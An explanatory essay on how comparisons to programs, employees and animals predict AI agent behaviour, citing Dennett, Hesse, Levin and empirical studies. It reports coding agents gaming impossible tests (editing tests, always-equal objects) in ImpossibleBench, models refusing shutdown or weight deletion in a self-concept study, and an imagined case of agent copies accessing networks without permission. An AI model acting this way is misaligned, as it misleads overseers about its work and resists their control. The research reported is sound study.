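# Metaphors for artificial agents: how to predict with them and how to choose among them

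## What it means to predict an artificial agent by comparison

An artificial agent is a built system that observes its surroundings, chooses among actions and acts over several steps. Most agents in use today combine a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, with tools for running commands, editing files or browsing the web. People who work with such agents or write rules for them need some idea of what the agents will do, and usually nobody can work that out from the system's inner parts. So people compare the agent to something familiar, such as a computer program, a person or an animal, and expect it to behave similarly. A comparison that gives good predictions for one question can give bad ones for another.

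### One agent and one question

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a paper about automated auditors of AI systems, describes a test scenario in which someone asks a coding agent to change part of a program. The job counts as finished only when the program's automatic checks pass. These are mostly unit tests, short pieces of code that run a function on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Suppose also that the agent has orders not to change the tests, and that one test is wrong, so no honest solution can pass it. When the work fails the checks, does the agent say so, or does it make them report success without doing the work?

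Suppose a coding agent is told to make its code pass a set of tests without changing the test file, and it can't. Someone who thinks of the agent as a program will expect it to follow its instructions, so it will leave the test file alone, fail, and print an error. Someone who thinks of it as a human employee will expect a message to the manager, because a competent programmer knows what tests are for and will have to answer for the work later, though some employees do cut corners. Someone who thinks of it as a trained dog will ask what training rewarded. If it rewarded passing tests, they will expect the agent to change the test file, unless training also enforced the rule against changing it.

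In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested eight models on nearly this question. They took tasks from two established sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (changes to real projects with many files), and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one problem, the right answer is 2 but the altered test requires 3. In a second version of each task, they kept the correct test and added another that contradicts it. The agents could read and edit the test files, but their instructions told them not to edit them and, in the main runs, to stop and explain if a test was flawed. No honest solution can pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

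GPT-5, the most capable model in the experiment, cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests and on 76% of those with a single wrong value, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with a single wrong value. Sometimes an agent edited the test. Other times it left the test file alone and wrote an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with, or code that tracks how often the test has called it and changes its answer accordingly. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest. When the agents could submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

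None of the three people would have predicted all of these results. The person who pictured a program did not expect clear orders to fail in half the runs. The person who pictured a dog cannot easily explain why a few sentences of English cut the rate from 92% to 1%. The person who pictured an employee could have foreseen the effects of the wording and the flag, but probably would not have guessed a rate of 54% for a worker told to stop and explain. Newer models still show the behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20% when the model was told not to use such tricks. All Things How, a technology site, reports 45% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand and come from a different set of tasks, so they can't be used to infer a trend from GPT-5 onward.

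### How developers build an agent

The core of the agent is a neural network, a very large set of numbers with a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. The network takes in text as a sequence of small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Ordinary software picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the arithmetic again. Developers write the procedure but not the numbers.

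The numbers come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers start with random numbers and run the network over an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. At each step, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the piece of text that actually came next. A network that predicts well has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and the styles of many kinds of writers, so it can continue a sermon or a bug report.

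Post-training narrows the model's behavior. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it produce its own, score them, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This stage produces the Assistant persona, the character in whose voice the model answers users. One theory, the persona selection model, holds that post-training mostly selects this character from the many that the model learned in pre-training. A model can also get a high score in a way the designer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking, and training then strengthens that habit along with the good ones.

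A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, often called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, scans its output for a request to use one, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. During a task, the model has access to the text so far, but information from earlier tasks is available only if the scaffold saved it and puts it back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the system as a large language model, with gains in agentic coding and computer use. The same model can answer a question in a chat window and, inside a scaffold, rewrite a code base.

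The scaffold also changes behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests, average honest success across all the models rose from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, and average cheating rose from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones. Hiding the test files reduced cheating to nearly zero but also hurt honest performance. The scaffold is part of the agent, so a prediction based on the model alone is incomplete.

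Each of the three comparisons has some basis in how the agent was built. The scaffold is an ordinary program, people wrote most of the pre-training text, and post-training by score at least superficially resembles training an animal with treats.

### What a comparison claims

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, unlike thing, and an analogy draws out the similarities between them to explain or predict. *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, starts from similar definitions but then uses the two words more or less interchangeably, because people seem to process both in similar ways. The difference hardly matters for prediction either, so "comparison" covers both here. The source is the familiar thing one reasons from, and the target is the thing one reasons about.

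The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out comparisons in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* joins her table to a set of terms that it traces to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the list of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. For the coding agent and a human programmer, a short version might look like this:

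| | Human programmer (source) | Coding agent (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Reads instructions in ordinary language | Does the same |
| Positive | Writes, runs and repairs code | Does the same |
| Negative | Remembers last month's work unaided | Has only what the scaffold supplies |
| Negative | Has a salary and a career at stake | Has neither |
| Neutral | Reports a test that no honest code can pass | Unknown until someone looks |

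A prediction by comparison is a claim about the neutral row. The rows above it contain nothing to predict, since people already know whether the comparison holds there. This is easy to forget in practice. When someone lists striking similarities between agents and people, the audience comes away feeling that the list also covers the neutral row.

Benjamin Franklin distinguished between the two in 1749. He listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Laboratory electricity was also attracted to pointed metal, but he did not know whether lightning was. He thought it probable, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." *ImpossibleBench* provides the corresponding experiment for the last row of the table.

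The number of similarities is a poor guide to whether such a claim will hold. It matters more whether they are relevant to the conclusion. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might have inhabitants, because they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities lend the conclusion very little support. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a structure like morphine's, and noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. From these few similarities, he guessed that the compound might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

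Hesse tried to capture the difference with a causal condition. Within the source, the known features must be causally connected with the feature one wants to carry over, and there must be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target. A human programmer reports a bad test partly because she understands what tests are for, and partly because she will have to face her colleagues next week. The first cause may well have a counterpart in the coding agent, whose pre-training text often explains what tests are for, but the second has no obvious counterpart. The employee comparison therefore gives some reason to expect an honest report from the agent, but noticeably less than it would give for a new human hire.

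The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards Hesse's condition as on the right track but too strict, since Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve particulars and the thirteenth. It adds that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy. It also notes that calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has a certain probability or only that it deserves serious consideration. Most comparisons for artificial agents seem to show only that a conclusion is plausible in the second sense. For example, the thought that an agent might alter the test, as a dog would go for the treat, is a good reason to run an experiment but not to assign a probability such as 54%.

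### Three ways to predict a system

Hesse's scheme applies to any pair of things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked on a narrower question, how to predict what a system will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, the player would predict what the machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. This always works in principle, but a computer has far too many physical variables for it to be practical. People therefore keep this stance for breakdowns, such as when the machine does not respond because it is unplugged.

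A player who takes the design stance predicts a chess computer's moves by assuming that each part performs its function. If the player knows the program, they can follow its instructions to work out the computer's reply. These predictions fail when something malfunctions. Dennett adds that by 1971 the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

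The player can still predict the chess machine's move by asking which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information the machine has about the board. This approach, called the intentional stance, treats the machine as if it had beliefs and desires. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good. A weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong at any moment, and the intentional stance gives the player no warning of this.

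Dennett calls the choice among the stances "pragmatic". The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. The intentional stance is justified because it yields good predictions where the other two yield no usable ones. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a detailed summary of his later essay "True Believers", explains his mature view that a system really has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing further to find out about whether it has them. On this view, even a thermostat has a few minimal beliefs. Many philosophers would resist this account of what belief is, but one can use the stance to predict without settling the question.

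We can use the intentional stance to predict what the coding agent will do only once we have specified its goal. The chess example makes this easy to miss because the goal of chess is given, whereas the coding agent's goal is in dispute. An agent that aims at a correct program will rationally report the bad test, while one that aims at a passing run will just as rationally get around it.

The human and animal comparisons are two ways to fill this gap. Someone who compares the agent to an employee assumes it has human goals, such as doing the job properly and keeping the manager's trust, and human knowledge of what tests are for. Someone who compares it to a dog assumes it wants whatever training rewarded and has beliefs about which cues lead to that reward. Both are making intentional predictions. Dennett illustrates this kind of prediction with a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and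 cheese at another. Everyone knows which way the mouse will go, without having read any maze experiments, because everyone supposes that it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat.

He also insists that the stance does not require human goals. An observer faced with unknown creatures on a distant planet would apply only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and would have no reason to expect human inclinations or quirks. Treating an agent as an intentional system is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it resembles a human being. People often move from the first claim to the second without noticing.

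Comparing an agent to a program uses the design stance, and it works very well for the scaffold. If the scaffold allows ten submissions, for example, the run will end after the tenth. The comparison works less well for the network, because nobody designed its functional parts and its weights are unlabeled. But we can still treat training as the designer, as biologists treat natural selection as the designer of a wing, and predict that the model will do what scored highly in training.

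Philosophers who study technical artefacts have split the design stance into one version that reasons from what the designer intended and another that reasons from function alone. The two can give different predictions about the coding agent. Its developers presumably intended it to work honestly, but a scoring procedure based only on test results would have favoured any way of passing the tests. Researchers have since expressed Dennett's stances mathematically, so that one can measure which of them fits a system's behaviour.

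### Why program, human and animal

People have compared AI with far more than three things. LawAI's review gives an admittedly incomplete list of 55 comparisons and sorts them into five groups by what they describe. Three of the groups cover what AI is (such as software, brain, mind and alien), how it works (such as "autocomplete on steroids") and how people relate to it (such as tool and animal). The other two cover what people use AI for and what side effects it has. Together they contain about two dozen comparisons, such as weapon, judge, new electricity and environmental pollutant.

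The list of metaphors is still changing. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Many Minds, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through seven of the most widely used metaphors for AI, and the episode notes refer to discussions of language models as parrots, blurry JPEG images, role players, crowds and mirrors.

Maas compiled the 55 metaphors for policymakers, and he holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for his readers. Calling AI the new electricity makes a point about its spread through the economy, and no single observation would refute it. But a comparison used to predict behaviour can be wrong. If it led someone to expect that the agent would leave the test unaltered, and the agent altered it, the comparison was wrong on that question.

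A useful source for predicting behaviour must itself take in information and respond to it, and people must have long experience of how it behaves. These requirements shorten the list considerably. Electricity and pollutants fail the first, and aliens fail the second because nobody has observed one, so anyone who predicts from aliens is relying on films or on a general sense that anything might happen. The parrot and autocomplete metaphors do describe part of the mechanism, but *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) identifies the problem with them. The phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that stitches word sequences together by probability and without regard to meaning, is literally true of what training aims at, but that aim does not capture everything the finished model can do.

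Most of the remaining metaphors compare the agent to a program (software, tool, robot), a human being (mind, employee, adviser, role player) or an animal (organism). The grouping is rough, and "optimization process" doesn't fit comfortably in any of the three, but these are the sources that ordinary people know well enough to form expectations that could turn out wrong.

### Whether to compare at all

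Some writers on AI risk would abandon all or nearly all prediction by comparison. Their main complaint is that speakers choose comparisons to suit the impression they want to give. A speaker who wants to convey danger compares training a model to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but can tear off a person's face when grown. A golden retriever would have been just as easy to choose and would have left the opposite impression, and no finding about the model supports either choice. Worse, the comparison is so vivid that listeners mistake it for a theory of how the system works and form detailed expectations that nobody has argued for.

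These critics accept comparisons that explain an idea, but they would accept a comparison as an argument only if someone had gathered all the relevant cases, including both the retrievers and the chimpanzees, and worked out how often each outcome occurs. Otherwise, they say, people should argue directly from evidence about the system.

Defenders of analogy usually reply that direct arguments borrow their terms too. A critic who sets analogies aside but describes future AI systems as born into society, shaped by people and surrounded by human company is still comparing them to children, though less openly than someone who says "child". An open comparison at least lets the listener see what to challenge. Technical terms such as "reward", "learning" and "agent" are also borrowed. LawAI cites research in which AI researchers tended to define AI by technical function while policymakers tended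 to define it by human-like performance, and the second kind of definition may steer attention toward future threats.

That everyone borrows words is a good reply to a ban on comparisons, but it doesn't make inferences from those words any stronger. If someone has run the relevant experiment, its result outweighs any comparison. Comparisons matter most when nobody has run it yet, because the model is new, the scaffold is untried, or the situation is too expensive or dangerous to stage. In those cases they can suggest what to look for, and a fairly easy way to answer the complaint about selection is to ask what several different comparisons would lead one to expect before settling on any of them.

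A writer can also borrow a human word without inferring anything from the comparison. Zhong and colleagues report a "cheating rate", and cheating is a human notion that implies intent and blame. But they define the rate as the share of impossible tasks that an agent passes, so a reader who thinks that no machine can cheat can still use the 54% figure.

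## Stating what is to be predicted, and of what

Zhong and colleagues could count cheating because they had first defined it and specified which agents they would test and under which instructions. People who argue over whether an agent is "really" a program or "more like" an employee have usually settled none of this. One may be thinking about whether the agent can write working code, and the other about whether it will admit it when it can't. Nobody can judge a comparison until they know which feature they want to carry over to the agent.

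### Lenses chosen for a purpose

The biologist Michael Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, says one should never hire an orthopaedic surgeon who doesn't think the body works as a machine, or a psychotherapist who thinks it does. The two may treat the same patient, but the surgeon needs to know how a bone bears weight, and the psychotherapist needs to know what the patient wants and fears. Levin concludes that "machine" and "agent" are lenses, not statements of what a thing is. Choosing one means proposing a set of tools for dealing with the thing and betting that they will work.

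In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) places these tools along what he calls an axis of persuadability. To change what a clock does, one has to rewire it. One can change what a thermostat does by resetting its target temperature, and what a dog does by giving it rewards, without knowing how its brain changes. A person may change course on hearing a good argument. The further along the axis a system lies, the less one needs to know about its insides to change what it does.

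Levin says the axis is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but he puts more weight on the claim that a system's place on it has to be found by experiment, because it can't be inferred from the system's materials or origin. He applies this to things people build, and his list of bad hires also includes an AI engineer who thinks "we know what it can do because we built it".

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, tried this on simple sorting algorithms, the short procedures students learn for putting a list of numbers in order. They had each number follow the sorting rule by itself, swapping places with others, and "froze" some numbers so that they could not move when the rule required it. These versions sorted lists with frozen numbers better than the standard versions did. Some lists became less ordered for a while as numbers moved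 around a frozen one. When they mixed numbers that followed two different rules, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster, although neither rule refers to the rule a neighbour follows.

The paper's term for the detour, "delayed gratification", refers to a measure of order lost and regained, and that measure isn't evidence that a list of numbers wants anything. The experiment shows that people who had every line of a short program still had to run it to find out what it would do. People who work with a neural network have less information to predict from, because nobody wrote its numbers.

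Although the lens depends on the purpose, Levin denies that every choice is equally good. He would compare lenses by how much prediction and control each one yields for the effort and knowledge it takes. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams does not help anyone predict it, and managing a dog nerve cell by nerve cell would take more work than anyone could finish.

This seems a good reply, provided that both lenses are used to answer the same question. The surgeon and the psychotherapist never compete, because they want to know different things. Levin's measure has no units, so we can't use it to decide how much extra accuracy is worth an extra week of work. It also combines prediction with control, but a user may steer a coding agent quite well with polite instructions and still have no idea how often it will ignore them. A plainer test for prediction alone is whether what one expected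 happened.

*There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, which Levin wrote with Josh Bongard, adds that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, since both make people deal with it less effectively. That may be true on average, but for a particular agent with access to a payroll, one error could easily do far more harm than the other.

### What one name can cover

A name such as "Claude" can refer to at least five things, and a question that makes sense for one may not make sense for another.

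The trained network is the set of numbers that training produced. One can ask what share of a set of programming problems it can solve. It makes no sense to ask what it learned from yesterday's users, because the network does not learn from conversations while they happen, as *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The developer may later train on records of those conversations, but that produces a different network.

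The Assistant persona is a character, and so a way of responding. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, asks what people recognise when they read an unfamiliar text and find it "so Claude". He compares it to hearing that a guitar solo is in David Gilmour's style. We can reasonably ask whether the Assistant would tell a user that her business plan is bad, since the persona seems to govern much of what an agent does. But it makes no more sense to ask which computer the persona is on than to ask the same of Gilmour's style. Recognising Claude's style does not establish what produced the text, because a human parodist can write in that style and Claude can follow an instruction to drop it. Loi admits that people may be recognising only pet phrases. He proposes, but has not run, a test with those phrases and the brand name removed.

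The deployed system is the network together with its scaffold, instructions, tools and saved memory. A shop owner can usefully ask whether her support agent will issue a refund without permission this month, but not whether it would do so whatever its tools and instructions. Changing those gives her a different system, and *ImpossibleBench* showed how much behaviour can change when they do. A product can also keep its name when the network inside it changes, and some services send one message to a standard model and the next to a slower reasoning model.

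One running copy is the network at work on a single conversation or task, regardless of which machines it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip may serve many conversations at once. For reasons like these, Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of the conversation, and not to the network or the hardware. We can sensibly ask whether this copy, which has just read the faulty test, will edit it, but not what the copy thinks about while the user is at lunch, because the network computes nothing between turns.

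Many copies can also work together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined household in 2030 where Claude offers to speed up the internet connection and the user taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The user could have asked beforehand whether the group would stay on networks it had permission to use. The question "Did it know that it was trespassing?" has no clear answer, since one agent may have found the way in and another approved it.

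Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify units with stable, coherent goals, because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever made the choice. A forecaster needs only a unit that observers can recognise and whose actions they can record. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) faces the same difficulty of choosing a unit when counting AI individuals that can be cloned or forked, and considers counting basic computations instead.

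### Copies, memory and continuity

A person's body, memories and character normally stay together, so it is clear what it means to ask whether a person will resist being replaced. In an artificial agent, they can be separated. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the self of a single conversation as like a piece of text, because people can edit the transcript, copy it, merge it with another and have a different model continue it.

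Philosophers disagree about how much connects one step of a conversation to the next. Jonathan Birch thinks that little more than the transcript and the unchanged network connects them, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also draws on its own intermediate results for all the earlier text, which carry much more information than the words do. The dispute matters less for prediction, because the same network can recompute those results from the transcript. If a service switches networks partway through a conversation, the new network will compute different results from the same transcript.

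Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether it matters what a model takes "I" to mean. They trained five open models on short dialogues that identified the model with one of five things: its weights (the numbers in the network), the running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues gave only definitions, such as "you end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere", and they filtered out any that expressed wishes or values.

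They then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of these things and keep the rest. Models trained to identify with their weights refused the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did. The increase was 52 points for models trained to identify with the running process, and only 8 for those trained to identify with the goal. Refusals to give up the things a model was not trained to identify with mostly fell.

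The results changed when an identical deployment elsewhere would take over the work. Models that identified with their weights then approved their own shutdown, including the deletion of the local weights, in 74% of responses, compared with 47% for untrained models and 11% for models that identified with the running process. Training on the four self-descriptions that allow several selves at once also raised models' approval of making a copy of themselves that served no purpose, from 15% to between 42 and 53%.

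The models made all of these choices in made-up scenarios, without tools or access to their own weights, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the figures are weak evidence about what a working agent would do. They do show that "will the agent resist being shut down?" is several questions. Someone who asks it has to specify what ends, what carries on elsewhere, and what the model has been told about itself in training or instructions.

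Asking the agent which of these things it is won't reliably answer the question. The blog post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* tested models whose instructions gave them a contradictory identity, and they often preferred to keep it when offered a coherent one. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Kinds of question

Once the thing is fixed, one still has to decide what to ask about it. The examples below all concern the coding agent.

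| Kind of question | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can it do this when it is set up to try? | Can it repair a bug in an unfamiliar project within an hour? |
| Disposition | What does it tend to do when it could do several things? | Does it report an impossible test or get around it? |
| Type of error | When it fails, how does it fail? | Does a faulty date calculation crash or return a believable wrong date? |
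| Response to further training | What changes if developers train it again? | If they penalise edits to test files, does it stop cheating or find another trick? |
| Behaviour of a group | What happens when several agents interact? | Do five copies catch one another's mistakes or repeat them? |

Answering one kind of question about an agent rarely answers another. GPT-5 is capable, but it still cheated often in *ImpossibleBench*. Two agents may get the same share of dates right but do very different amounts of damage if, when they get a date wrong, one stops with an error message and the other sends out the wrong invoices.

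Capability often needs to be split into separate capacities, because an agent can be strong in one and weak in another. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, choosing, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A coding agent, for example, may plan well within a task but keep nothing from it for the next one.

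### From a vague question to a testable one

A question is testable if two people who disagree about the answer would agree afterwards on who was right. A testable question has to name an event, the conditions, a time limit and what counts as yes. Suppose a manager asks, "Can we trust the coding agent?" She can make this question testable in three steps.

1. She names the thing and the event: "When the agent we have deployed meets a test that no honest code can pass, will it get around the test?"
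2. She adds conditions and a time limit: "We give it 100 such tasks from our own projects, with one hour for each. Its instructions tell it to leave the test files alone and to report a faulty test. Will it get around the tests?"
3. She says what counts as yes: "Will its work pass the faulty test in more than 10 of those 100 tasks? A report, a refusal or running out of time counts as not passing. If one of our own tools crashes, we run that task again."

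The limit of 10 should come from the decision she faces. It could be, for instance, the rate above which she would want a person to check every change.

The rule for counting refusals can change the result a good deal. Hao and Ho gave their models fixed scenarios with labelled options, usually drew 64 responses for each, and varied the order of the options. They excluded responses without a decision from most of their rates, but when the proposal was to copy a deployment, they counted a refusal to decide as not approving. If 40 of 100 responses are approvals, 40 are objections and 20 are refusals to choose, approval is 50% under the first rule and 40% under the second.

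With the question in this form, people who picture the agent as a program, an employee or a dog can each write down a number before anyone runs the tasks. It is much narrower than the manager's first question. She won't learn from the answer whether the agent might delete a customer's files or leak a password, and would need a separate question for each.

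## Comparing the agent with a computer program or a tool

A manager who wants to know how often her coding agent will get around a faulty test can start from the fact that the agent is software. It runs on ordinary computers, and its developers know how they trained it and what the scaffold allows. She can use such facts to predict some of its behavior without assuming that it resembles anything alive. This is Dennett's design stance, and for a few questions it gives the safest predictions anyone can make about an agent. The approach goes wrong mostly when people stop reasoning from how the particular system works and expect it to behave like familiar programs, such as a spreadsheet.

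### What follows from the construction

A trained network is a file of numbers, so a copy of it can do whatever the original can. Copies also tend to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, whereas among a thousand clerks with different habits, some would probably notice the ambiguity and ask. Copies that check one another's work are therefore likely to miss the same mistakes.

The network also does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, whether it is writing a shopping list or a proof. The time a task takes therefore depends on how much text the model writes and how long its tools run, and much less on how hard a person would find the task. A model can do more computation on a hard problem by writing more before it answers, and developers train reasoning models to do this.

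The network also does not tire, since its numbers stay the same while it works. It should treat the thousandth invoice like the first if the scaffold presents each one in a new conversation. This prediction may fail if all thousand are in one long conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), notes that accuracy can decline over long exchanges. Starting a new conversation may help with this decline, which looks like fatigue, but a rest would change nothing.

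Every network has a context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. When the record of a task outgrows the window, the scaffold has to drop or shorten part of the record, and a dropped instruction has no further effect. An agent may therefore follow a rule for hours and then break it without any sign of doubt, whereas a person who has half forgotten a rule often remembers that there was one.

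People who call the agent a tool also assume that people set its goals. Freire and colleagues define an "agentic tool" as a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, while its objectives and limits come from people. That is a fair description of a coding agent, and it suggests that the agent will start work only when someone starts it. It is little help in predicting how the agent will pursue the goal. Unlike a hammer, an agent can make unfinished work look finished, and the agents in *ImpossibleBench* found several ways of doing this with broken code.

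### Counting letters

For a couple of years, language models that could write a fluent essay were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Knowing that the network receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters, gives a reason to check for this error. Comparing the model with a human writer doesn't, because anyone who can write the essay can count to three.

A network receives text as pieces called tokens, each represented by a number. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", and the network receives 359, 71 and 66291. It can't tell from the number 66291 alone that the fragment has two p's. The network can know a token's letters only if it learned them in training, whereas a person can read them off the page.

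A language model can still spell many of the words it receives as tokens. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, and it got 99.9% of them right. Other models were less accurate. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of its tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B only 59%. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that tokens don't make it impossible to count letters. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers of r's in its tokens, so a network could in principle store a count for every token and add them up.

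Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested how much splitting text into tokens matters. For *CharBench* they drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large body of text and asked seven non-reasoning models about them. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 89% of the time. Success had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05 on average), and a stronger one with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Tokens mattered more for questions about a letter's position, which the models got wrong more often when the letter was in a longer token.

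A forecaster who knows about tokens can predict that a model may miscount letters even if it writes fluently, but can't predict which words it will get wrong. Some small models hardly count at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models from the Gemma and Qwen families answered "1" to most questions, whatever the word.

The strawberry question also shows how a forecast of this kind holds up over time. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models of November 2025 answered it correctly when asked directly, but made-up words and misspellings such as an extra r could still cause errors. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. Reasoning models can get around the tokens by writing out the letters one by one, though not always smoothly. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture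 for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints one model's attempt at "strawberrry". The output lists all eleven letters and correctly counts four r's, but then questions the result and at one point gives the ordinary spelling only two.

An agent with tools can write a line of code to count letters instead of counting them itself. Someone predicting its errors with letters should therefore first ask whether it is likely to do so.

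### Predicting from the training task

McCoy and colleagues made a bolder kind of prediction, based on the task that shaped the system rather than on a detail of its machinery such as tokens. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal, and they take it from cognitive science and biology. For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried food. This suggests that nutcrackers should have the better memory for places, and tests show that they do.

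McCoy and colleagues reasoned that training a model to predict the next word of Internet text would affect its performance even on tasks unrelated to predicting words. They expected the model to do better on tasks that are common in Internet text than on equally simple tasks that are rare there. They also expected it to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely.

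The argument about answers runs through Bayes' rule. The model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

If only one sentence fits a coded message, a model that had learned the code perfectly would give every other sentence a P(input | output) of zero. P(output), the probability of the sentence in general, would then not affect the choice. A model that has learned the code imperfectly still treats several sentences as possible, so P(output) shifts its choice toward the most ordinary of them. McCoy and colleagues claim that the problem has this form, not that the network calculates these two terms.

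Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and they found it about 60 times as often in Internet text as a shift of 2. They gave coded sentences to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with the shift and a worked example. Some of the sentences came from a news service. They made others by replacing words in those sentences with unlikely ones, and they made the least likely sentences by shuffling the words as well.

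When a cipher shifted each letter by 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. On ordinary sentences, it scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but 2% with a shift of 2. A person who can undo a shift of 3 can undo a shift of 2, so comparing GPT-4 with a person fails badly here. Comparing it with ordinary software also fails badly, because the shift would then be a single number that the user can change.

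Other pairs of tasks gave the same pattern. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Form a word from a list of words | From their first letters: 76% | From their second letters: 3% |
| Multiply a number and add another | 9/5 and 32, as for Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | 7/5 and 31: 0% |
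| Turn English into a play language | Pig Latin: 39% | An invented variant with a different ending: 13% |

The errors are better evidence than the scores, because the theory predicts which wrong answer the model will give. When McCoy and colleagues coded a sentence about building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". It decoded "very beige responsibility" as "very big responsibility". With a shift of 10, which it had barely learned, it sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

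GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the sample of Internet text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its training text may have differed from their sample. If so, a count of web pages isn't enough to predict exactly how tasks will rank in difficulty for a model. They also used the plainest prompts, and claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that a model could not do them.

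### What reasoning models changed

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. The model formed words from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time. The gap partly came back when they made the tasks harder. For example, o1 again sorted better in alphabetical than in reverse order when every word in the list began with "i". It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for some of the rare tasks, even when it got them right.

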